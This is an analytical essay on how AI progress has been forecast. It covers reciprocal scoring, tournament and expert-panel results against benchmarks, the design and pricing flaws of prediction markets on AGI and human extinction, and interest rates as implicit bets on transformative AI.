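1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that cannot see each other's work.
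2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The organiser pays people more the closer they come to that median, with a penalty that grows with the square of the gap.

The organiser can pay as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about 2100. Forecasters don't know what the other group will answer, but they know its members have good records and also want a prize. If the other group is going to research the question properly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

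The weakness is that any answer pays if everyone gives it. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win only if they all agree. Someone who does no work writes zero, a quick search suggests 100 million and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three write zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by writing 500 million, so they have to do the modelling too. The argument assumes that everyone who does the modelling expects the others who do it to reach the same answer.

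Most forecasters also care about being right, whatever the prize. If someone puts weight *a* on the truth and weight *b* on the prize, and both penalties are quadratic, their best answer is

forecast = (a × own estimate + b × expected median of the others) / (a + b)

People who expect the others to have reached about the same estimate as they did lose nothing by being honest.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in a June 2021 experiment with 1,284 members of the public, who all forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers offered some people a chance at five $100 prizes for accuracy. They offered others the same prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and told the rest that a lottery would decide the winners.

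People who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate in their central estimates as people rewarded for accuracy. The two groups' median scores were −0.52 and −0.53 respectively, where lower is better, compared with −0.34 for the lottery group. The first group did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range of values each person gave. This is a good result for questions about the next four weeks, where superforecasters have repeatedly shown that they are worth imitating, but nobody has shown this for questions about AI in 2100.

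### When everyone makes the same mistake

Reciprocal scoring cannot distinguish an accurate panel from one whose members share an error. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of the olympiad gold that AI won in July 2025. Suppose someone in 2022 had thought the chance was 50% and had correctly guessed the superforecasters' answer. Under reciprocal scoring with a quadratic penalty, they would have lost 0.23 points for writing 50% and none for writing 2.3%. Scored against the actual outcome, the penalties would have been 0.25 for 50% and 0.95 for 2.3%. The organiser would therefore have paid more for the much worse forecast. Someone who also cared about accuracy, but only one-ninth as much as about the prize, would still have written about 7%.

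Karger and colleagues expected this problem, but they thought that people with strong records were unlikely to share a bias and that large teams would find any useful information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But in 2022 the evidence that AI was improving quickly was well known. McCluskey's difficulty was that other people had seen it and thought it was hype.

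The XPT's result also undermines the assumption that people who research a question carefully will agree. After four months, superforecasters and experts were still far apart on AI, so anyone who wanted to predict the other group's median had to study that group's opinions as well as the question itself. Two friends on opposite teams could also have agreed on their answers beforehand, which is why Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the teams anonymous.

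The XPT reduced this problem by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their guesses about others' forecasts. This removed the pressure to conform from their own forecasts about 2100, but left them with no direct financial reason to get those forecasts right. The people who best guessed others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction, and the institute is testing whether skill at guessing is an early sign of reliability. A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is near the middle will be good at guessing the middle.

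### Waiting until after AGI

Another proposal, discussed on LessWrong, would pay forecasters for accurate answers, but much later. They would answer hard questions now, and the organisers would settle those questions only once AGI existed, if it arrived within 30 years. An AGI could presumably work out the answers better and more cheaply than people can. The proposer gave more than a 20% chance that contracts signed before AGI would stay valid for a significant time afterwards.

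A critic replied that any chance of not being paid reduces the effort forecasters put in. If they see a 20% chance that the organiser will still be able to pay, and expect money to be worth a tenth as much by then, a $10,000 prize is worth $200 to them even if they don't mind waiting. That might buy a few hours of work on a question that needs weeks. The long delay would also stop forecasters from learning from their results. The critic gave less than a 4% chance that such a system would add $1 million of value over paying clever people for their best opinions. The proposer gave only a 2% chance that anyone would find the idea useful in ten years.

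They disagreed about how to account for the chance that the forecaster dies before being paid. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of dying within a week, and $50 today buys a promise of $70 in two weeks. A simple calculation gives an expected loss of $15. The proposer thought it could still be a good deal, because people who wouldn't have spent the $50 within the week lose nothing by dying without it. That is reasonable for spare money, but forecasters mostly invest time, and they can't get back the hours they spend on a forecast in what turns out to be their last week. The proposer accepted that the objection is stronger when the investment is time.

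The prize could also distort the answers, because it would be worth more in some futures than in others. On a question such as whether AGI will leave people better off, a forecaster would care more about being right in the futures where the prize is worth having, and would overstate their probability.

One suggestion was to run a chain of one-year markets, each paying out according to the price in the next, so that traders would get some money every year. But if prices stayed wrong for five years, a trader who knew better would have to wait five years to profit. Until the final year, the chain pays people for predicting other people's opinions, much as reciprocal scoring does.

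### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, a count that treats the parts of each of the 59 separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament, it reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to do:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
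|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts would have scored about six bits higher than the superforecasters by the measure that Christiano and Yudkowsky used, enough to multiply an observer's relative trust in the experts by about 65. But the rapid improvement of language models affected all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

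The experts' advantage also disappears across all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on those in the experts' own fields. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance.

The experts' better record on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

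Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about things that change slowly, which favors these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

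### From benchmarks to the end of the century

The institute had hoped to use the early answers to judge whose views about the distant future to trust. It compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

This is weak evidence that no connection exists. With 169 people, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, which makes any real correlation look smaller. Still, an observer can't yet use someone's record to 2025 as a reason to believe their estimate for 2100.

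A shortage of data is only part of the problem. In the XPT, the people most and least worried about AI hardly differed in their forecasts of 2030 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, but they disagreed about what high scores would mean. A superforecaster could have predicted every score correctly and still thought that the models were good at narrow tasks and far from general intelligence. As with Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, a result that both sides expected can't settle that disagreement.

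Forecasts of extinction from AI also depend on judgments that benchmarks don't test. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median forecast for extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to only 1%. Persuading them that AGI was coming soon would therefore have removed little of their disagreement with the experts. The correlations also concern risk, not dates, so they don't rule out that people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast the arrival of AGI well. Nobody can test for that link until more of the timeline forecasts have come due.

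### Close for 2025, too low for 2026

People who expected fast progress had a better year in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that 421 people made around the start of that year in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had worked in AI for no more than a few years, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close:

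| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
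| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The starting figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath were already out of date when many respondents answered, because OpenAI had just announced scores of 71.7% and 24% for its o3 model. The largest error was in the revenue forecast, which was too low. Its starting figure was also a few months old, but even tripling the up-to-date figure would have given only about $19 billion. Respondents did overestimate public alarm. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

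Todd's October 2026 review found that nearly every group had expected too little progress. Much of his evidence came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% expected 90% or more. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most, but he forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which AI exceeded in 2025.

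The two reviews are consistent because the Digest's respondents were forecasting only one year ahead, and much of the jump came after that year ended. The ratio of solved to unsolved FrontierMath problems roughly tripled between April and December 2025, then rose more than twentyfold over the next nine months. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

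The groups also differed. Fewer of LEAP's experts than of the Digest's respondents expected very fast progress, and LEAP's experts started from a lower FrontierMath score. Their survey listed the best score as 19%, Epoch AI's own measurement, while many of the Digest's respondents had seen OpenAI's 24% several months earlier. The reviews' findings on revenue match. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

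Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the seven by 2040, and Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

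Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But the LEAP questions had fixed wording and dates, so he could not choose how to score them. He also reports a forecast of his own that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on total output or employment by now.

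### What LEAP's experts expected in 2026

LEAP pays its experts well by the standards of forecasting. They get $2,000 a year for completing every survey, or about $167 per survey. The median expert took 44 minutes, which comes to about $227 an hour. Superforecasters get half as much per survey and took 90 minutes, so they earned about $56 an hour. By comparison, the Metaculus tournament might have paid about $9 an hour.

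Most of this money is for taking part. LEAP adds prizes for accuracy, judged by proper scoring rules, and for the best written reasoning, but experts get their $167 regardless of how accurate they are. Each survey has five or six questions, so 44 minutes allows about eight minutes per question, including the written explanation, and Todd called his own forecasts rushed.

The panel is also an imperfect sample. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both differences, and the results hardly changed.

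In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

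The same experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least as large as that of a "technology of the millennium", a level that includes the industrial revolution. That level is close to the usual threshold for transformative AI, so they thought transformative AI by 2040 was considerably more likely than AGI by 2039. The two forecasts are consistent because AI could transform the world while still failing at a few kinds of office work, but a headline about "2050" would mislead readers about what the experts expected.

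Among people who answered both in mid-2025 and in 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect more than experts did, by 0.39 points compared with 0.20 on a scale that runs to 10. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Both groups may still have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours at that reliability by the end of 2026, but the evaluator METR had already measured three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

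Questions like the one about AGI depend on what the panel will say later, and this has caused confusion. In 2025 LEAP asked people what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that predicting how many panelists will choose an option doesn't give a probability that the option is true, and that someone could be almost certain of the 23% share or barely confident in it. The institute corrected the wording.

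### Being right and meaning it

Between 2022 and 2026, people who expected rapid progress usually forecast AI capabilities better. The XPT's experts beat its superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, the Digest's respondents did well on benchmarks, and company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early. *AI 2027* also did well. Its writers estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and in September 2026 the largest AI company was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

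The advantage is less clear among people who already follow AI closely. In the Digest's survey, those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

None of these forecasters had to risk their own money, so the results show how accurate their forecasts were but not whether they believed them. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for olympiad gold was badly wrong, though nobody doubts that they meant it. Company leaders have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but their forecasts were among the most accurate.

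The XPT did include a direct question about AGI, which next resolves in 2030. Forecasters estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The experts will gain 3.2 bits of credit over the superforecasters if he says so, and the superforecasters will gain 0.12 bits over the experts if he doesn't.

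## Public prediction markets on AGI and human extinction

The two largest real-money prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, also take bets on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Polymarket's contract, launched in October 2025, pays $1 if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces" by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed the contract at 14 cents, after traders had exchanged $68,632. Kalshi's contract is titled "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", but it also pays only if OpenAI announces that it has. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare's page for the contract, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, listed it at 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents before 2028 and 44 cents before 2030.

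Metaculus, where forecasters on the equivalent question earn points and no money, has a much more demanding definition. A single system has to do all of these things:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text.
- Control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions.
- Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average.
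- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS with its first program.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies this question word for word and lets people trade on it with play money. Other Manifold markets define AGI differently. In *AGI When?*, traders bet on the year in which an AI could pass a high-quality Turing test. The criteria for *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* require, among other things, a public demonstration of expert-level work in at least five fields.

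| Question | Deadline | Price or forecast | Activity | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2026 | 14% | $68,632 traded | By June 2026 |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2026, 2027 or 2029 | 15%, 26% or 44% | Not listed | Undated |
| Metaculus: the four tests | None | Median November 2030 | 1,900 forecasters | Second half of 2026 |
| Manifold: the same four tests | None before 2100 | Mean 2036 | 23 traders, 12,000 mana | Undated |
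| Manifold: a high-quality Turing test | 2050 | Mean 2046 | 1,100 traders, 1.1 million mana | May 2026 |
| Manifold: expert work in five fields | End of 2029 | 50% | 10 traders, 291 mana | Undated |

(Mana is Manifold's play money. In 2023, 100 mana cost about a dollar.)

Metaculus reports a median and the Manifold copy reports a mean, which could explain why their dates for the same event differ by more than five years. A few very late dates can make a mean years later, but how late they are doesn't affect the median. Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability after October 2036. If the dates in that quarter average 2055, the mean of the Metaculus forecast is about 2036, the same as Manifold's.

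The Turing test market is harder to explain. The expected year in Manifold's *AGI When?* was 2031 in April 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 two months later, while AI was improving faster than most people had forecast. If 2050 is the latest possible answer, as it appears to be, a mean of 2046 implies at most about a 20% chance that an AI passes before 2030. Yet the market's description names the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor as a model for its test, and when the market opened, Metaculus forecasters gave about an 88% chance that an AI would pass that version before 2030. It is unlikely that the market moved by ten years in two months because 1,100 people changed their minds.

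### When OpenAI announces AGI and when AGI exists

OpenAI could announce AGI before it has built any. It could also build AGI and avoid the word, or Google or Anthropic could get there first, and then the Polymarket and Kalshi contracts would pay nothing. The probability of an announcement is

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if it doesn't)

Two traders can agree on the 44% price for an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2030 while disagreeing widely about whether AGI will arrive by then and how OpenAI would behave. One might think that AGI is 80% likely, that OpenAI would announce it in half of those cases, and that there is a 20% chance of a false announcement if AGI doesn't arrive. That gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. The other might put AGI at only 20%, with an 80% chance of an announcement if it arrives and a 35% chance if it doesn't,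 which gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.44. Because both value the contract equally, they have no reason to trade with each other.

The Metaculus forecast implies roughly a 42% chance that a system passes the four tests before 2030. This doesn't support Kalshi's similar figure of 44%, because Kalshi's market is about a press release, while the Metaculus question requires a machine that can build a model car. Either event could happen years before the other, so the average of the two figures is not a meaningful probability.

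A detailed definition also causes problems. Gema and colleagues found so many errors in MMLU's virology answers that even a perfect model would probably score below the 75% that Metaculus requires. An honest system might therefore never pass, although Metaculus can also resolve the question based on a "confident credible statement" from the developers or a majority vote of a three-person committee.

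This may partly explain why the Metaculus date has hardly moved. *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 comparison of such forecasts, found a median of mid-2030. After more than a year of unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics and programming, the median had moved a few months later. The robot is a more likely obstacle than the virology questions, and some forecasters may not have updated.

### Why a 1% event can trade at 12 cents

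A buyer can't earn interest elsewhere on the money they spent on a contract until it pays out or they sell it. This matters most when the event is unlikely and the deadline is far off.

Suppose everyone thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening within three years, and money in the bank earns 4% a year. A "no" contract, which pays $1 after three years if the event hasn't happened, is then worth 0.99/1.04³, or about 88 cents, today. A "yes" and a "no" contract together pay $1, so a "no" price of 88 cents corresponds to a "yes" price of 12 cents. At that price, traders who are sure the event is overpriced expect to earn no more by betting against it than by leaving their money in the bank.

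The price doesn't have to be 12 cents. A "yes" contract is worth only 0.9 cents to these traders, so none of them would pay 12 for one. But if a few enthusiasts have pushed the price up to 12, nobody else has a reason to push it back down. More generally, for an event with probability p, a deadline T years away and an interest rate r, the price can sit anywhere between

p / (1 + r)^T and 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

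without offering anyone who believes p a better return than the bank. At 4% interest, the ranges are:

| What everyone believes | 1 year left | 3 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 5 cents | 1 to 12 cents | 1 to 33 cents |
| 10% | 10 to 13 cents | 9 to 20 cents | 7 to 39 cents |
| 50% | 48 to 52 cents | 44 to 56 cents | 34 to 66 cents |

A price can also fall without any change in beliefs. The 12-cent limit on the 1% event shrinks to 5 cents when a year is left before the deadline, so a chart of the price would look as though traders had become steadily less worried.

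Polymarket's contract had 14 months to run when it opened, so a trader who thought an announcement was 10% likely would have had no financial reason to sell "yes" at 14 cents. With four years left on Kalshi's contract, a trader whose probability was between about 34% and 51% would have no financial reason to buy or sell "yes" at 44 cents.

These calculations assume that the platform pays no interest on stakes. If it pays the full 4%, traders will pay 99 cents for "no" on a 1% event and the distortion disappears. If it pays 3%, the "yes" price can still be about 4 cents. Interest doesn't remove the other reasons to doubt a long-dated contract, such as the chance that the platform fails or that a dollar is worth less after AGI.

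Long-term bets tie up play money too. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong, points out that even people who bet against extinction on Manifold can get better annual returns in its other markets. A skilled trader who can make 20% a year elsewhere on the site would pay at most 57 cents for a three-year "no" on an event with a 1% chance, and so would not push the price of "yes" below 43 cents.

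### Nobody collects on extinction

In a market on human extinction, a correct "yes" pays out only when nobody is left to collect. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post about these forecasts, explains that this pushes traders towards "no". Someone who buys "yes" can still profit by selling later to a more worried buyer, but cannot gain by holding the contract until it resolves.

In September 2024, a Manifold market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 7%. For traders who care only about their winnings, a bet on "no" is as good as certain to pay, whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.01% or 50%. Only having their money locked up until the market closes keeps them from pushing the price of "yes" to zero. At 4% interest, with a little over five years left, they would stop once that price fell to about 19 cents. The 7% price was already well below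 that, so it didn't require these traders to hold any particular belief about AI.

Another market on the same question stood at 12%, but its title included the condition "resolves N/A in 2027". Manifold refunds stakes when a market resolves N/A, and the refund appears to be an attempt to remove the advantage of betting "no". Someone who buys "no" for 88 mana gets 88 back in 2027, not 100, and so gains nothing by pushing the price towards zero. But someone who thinks 12% is far too low also gains nothing by buying "yes" and waiting.

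The five-point gap between the two markets fits the theory that ordinary extinction markets understate what traders believe, but two prices from one day can't settle the matter, and different people may have traded in each market. Two Manifold markets on the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test bet also differed that day, at 59% and 55%, although neither had a refund to explain the difference. The extinction gap is much larger in terms of odds, so accidents of trading may not account for all of it. The odds implied by 12% are about 80% higher than those implied by 7%, compared with a difference of 18% for the Turing test markets.

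A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct* noticed that extinction from any cause had a lower price than extinction from AI alone. These prices are inconsistent, because extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI. In a normal market, traders would quickly correct them. If the prices were 5% and 7%, traders could buy "yes" on any cause for 5 and "no" on AI for 93, and collect at least 100 whatever happened. But a survivor would collect only on the "no", which they could have bought by itself for 93. Nobody makes money by fixing the contradiction, so it can last.

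A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls". Some users defend them as polls, arguing that most people on a play-money site answer in good faith and that the results look much like surveys of experts. They may be right, but then the market adds little to a survey, which counts each person once.

The obvious fix is to bet on a disaster that leaves people alive to collect. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%, with seven traders. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, objected that AI would kill everyone in most cases where it killed that many, so the market was about the much narrower possibility of half a billion deaths that left Manifold still able to pay out. Kendiukhov instead created markets that can pay out but only forecast Yudkowsky's opinion, by asking whether he will say that he is more than 50%, or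 more than 90%, sure of doom within a year.

Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. As in the XPT, if a forecast of 0% proved wrong, no one would be alive to penalise it. Smaller groups on the site expect the world economy to grow by an average of about 7% a year and the share of Americans with jobs to fall to about 40%, and these forecasts can be scored if humans survive.

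Contracts on extinction are unlikely to move to the real-money sites. Gouker (2026) reports in *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States* that the US Senate passed a bill in November 2026 to ban bets on death, assassination and war.

### The money in AGI markets

By June 2026 traders had exchanged about $78,000 on Polymarket's AGI contract, compared with $1.82 million on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month and $3.15 million on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. In November, two weeks before Anthropic went public, trading on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had reached $319,365. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported in late 2025 that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had totaled nearly $10 million,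 more than a hundred times the total on AGI.

Some markets on model rankings are small. Orrery's *Will OpenAI be the second-best AI Agent Lab* lists a set of contracts in which traders had exchanged only $43 to $176 on each company. The popular markets are about famous names and settle within weeks.

Trading volume also exaggerates what people have at stake, because it counts the same dollar every time it changes hands. The AGI contract's 504 traders had exchanged an average of $155 each. Suppose an expert spent a week studying OpenAI and concluded that the right price was 9 cents, not the market price of 14. Buying 5,000 "no" contracts at 86 cents would cost $4,300 and bring an expected profit of $250. The profit would be smaller in practice, because an order of that size would move the price. Struct put the contract's liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, at $9,139. The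 expert would earn far more by spending the week on a paid report.

The magazine Asterisk (2026) examined 5,703 settled contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but it found no significant relationship for shorter ones. AGI contracts last at least 90 days, so this evidence suggests that their low volume makes their prices less reliable. However, the finding is a correlation, and the subjects that attract the most money may also be easier to forecast. The AGI contract also isn't especially small by the magazine's figures, since the typical contract it judged potentially useful drew about $42,000.

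The article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, and so competes with prediction markets, but has also long been enthusiastic about them. The author was nonetheless unimpressed by the $25 million traded on which laboratory would have the top model. Many of those contracts cover a single week, and some are settled using Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. The author doubted that anyone choosing a model or writing a regulation could learn much from these contracts.

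### People who already know

OpenAI's leaders will decide whether the company announces AGI, so some of them will know before outside traders do. The Information reported that AI companies were trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander (2026) describes a trader who got 22 of 23 predictions about Google's search rankings right and made $1 million. Alexander thinks the trader must have worked at Google.

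Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for everyone who reads the price, since it makes the price more accurate. This is true of each trade, but insiders also drive away the people they trade against. Suppose someone who puts the chance of an announcement at 14% offers to sell "yes" contracts, and one buyer in ten is an insider who knows the announcement is coming. The chance of having to pay is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 23%. The seller has to charge about 23 cents to break even, and most people who think 14% is right will not trade.

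The effect of a few informed people is clearest in a small market. In May 2023, traders on a Manifold market anticipated a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many AI researchers. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* recounts how bets worth about $3 made the price jump. Other traders kept pushing it back down until a second buyer arrived and the pattern began to look suspicious. According to *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement*, a trader who had signed the statement and heard a rumour about its release time stayed up until 2 a.m. refreshing the page, and bet as soon as the statement appeared.

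An insider can also change the outcome. The head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words because people had bet on whether he would say them, which he called trolling. An OpenAI spokesperson could settle the AGI contracts just as easily, but a false announcement might cost the company far more than the few thousand dollars to be won.

Inside information matters in markets on next month's announcements, because an employee may know what OpenAI is about to release. It matters very little in markets on whether AGI will exist by 2035, because nobody has inside information about that.

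### Suits, invasions and AGI

On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the written conditions. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote by staking some of it on their answer, and those on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to vote the way the others will, much as forecasters do under reciprocal scoring, and the truth is usually the easiest answer to agree on.

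Traders sometimes dispute how a prediction market should be resolved. They bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, then argued over whether a particular jacket counted. The voters who settled the dispute changed sides several times before deciding on "no". In another case, traders who had bet that Ukraine would accept an American deal on minerals called for a vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. With two minutes left, an employee recommended "no", then saw that it was too late for the voters to switch and changed the recommendation to "yes". When American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion because they did not seem to be trying to control territory.

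Alexander thinks most of these were honest disagreements about ambiguous rules, and few compared with the about 6,000 markets the two sites settle each month. By November he was more critical, complaining in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions and keep exploiting their own resolution criteria.

Traders have disagreed about what counts as a suit, so they are unlikely to agree on what counts as AGI. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* defined AGI as a system that can understand, learn and apply its intelligence "much like a human being". The person who wrote that definition later deleted their account, and traders discussed whether to change the criteria. The contracts on an OpenAI announcement seem a sensible response to this difficulty, because almost anyone can tell whether a company has put out a statement, though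 "official representative" leaves some room for argument about an executive's remark in an interview. However, these contracts depend on what OpenAI announces rather than on whether AGI has arrived.

### Whose beliefs are in the price?

Everyone could see which side Caplan and Yudkowsky each took in their bet. The Polymarket price comes from 504 people, most of them anonymous, and they may not include the people who publicly predict AGI within a few years. Unless someone publishes their trades, the market can't show whether they believe what they say.

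The price also doesn't show the range of opinion. A price of 14 cents could come from traders who all believe the probability is 14%, or from a few who are nearly certain of an announcement and many who think it is absurd. Anyone whose probability falls within the lock-up range has no financial reason to trade, so the market doesn't record their view. The same goes for people who expect money to lose its value after AGI, though that should matter less for a contract on an announcement, since money will presumably still be usable the next day.

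Some of the traders may be AI programs. The *Asterisk* author's company had AI programs trading on a play-money market in January 2024, and they did better than most humans there. Alexander reports that by November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. If programs come to do most of the trading, the price may become a better forecast, but outsiders may learn even less from it about what anyone believes.

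Wealthy people with strong views about AGI have little reason to use these markets. A fund trying to bet $1 million on AGI's arrival would quickly run out of sellers on Polymarket, but it could buy that much stock in a chip company within seconds.

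## Interest rates and shares as large bets on AI

At the end of 2022 private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, a market big enough to absorb almost any bet on AI. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that anyone who expected transformative AI soon should be betting in that market. They reasoned that people who expect either riches or extinction have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise. Because long-term real rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were making a mistake worth about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

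### Why people would save less

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If enough people think like this, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders. Economists summarise the relationship in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (including the chance of dying), g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much.

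With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues assume that AI that does what people want would raise growth to 30% a year. If everyone were certain this was about to happen, the real rate would be 31%.

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year, and expect the same income as now if they survive. If they have no other reason to prefer money now, a lender will want $20 back for a $10 loan, an interest rate of 100%, because there is only a 50% chance that anyone will be around to repay it. A 5% chance of extinction would instead add about five percentage points to the interest rate.

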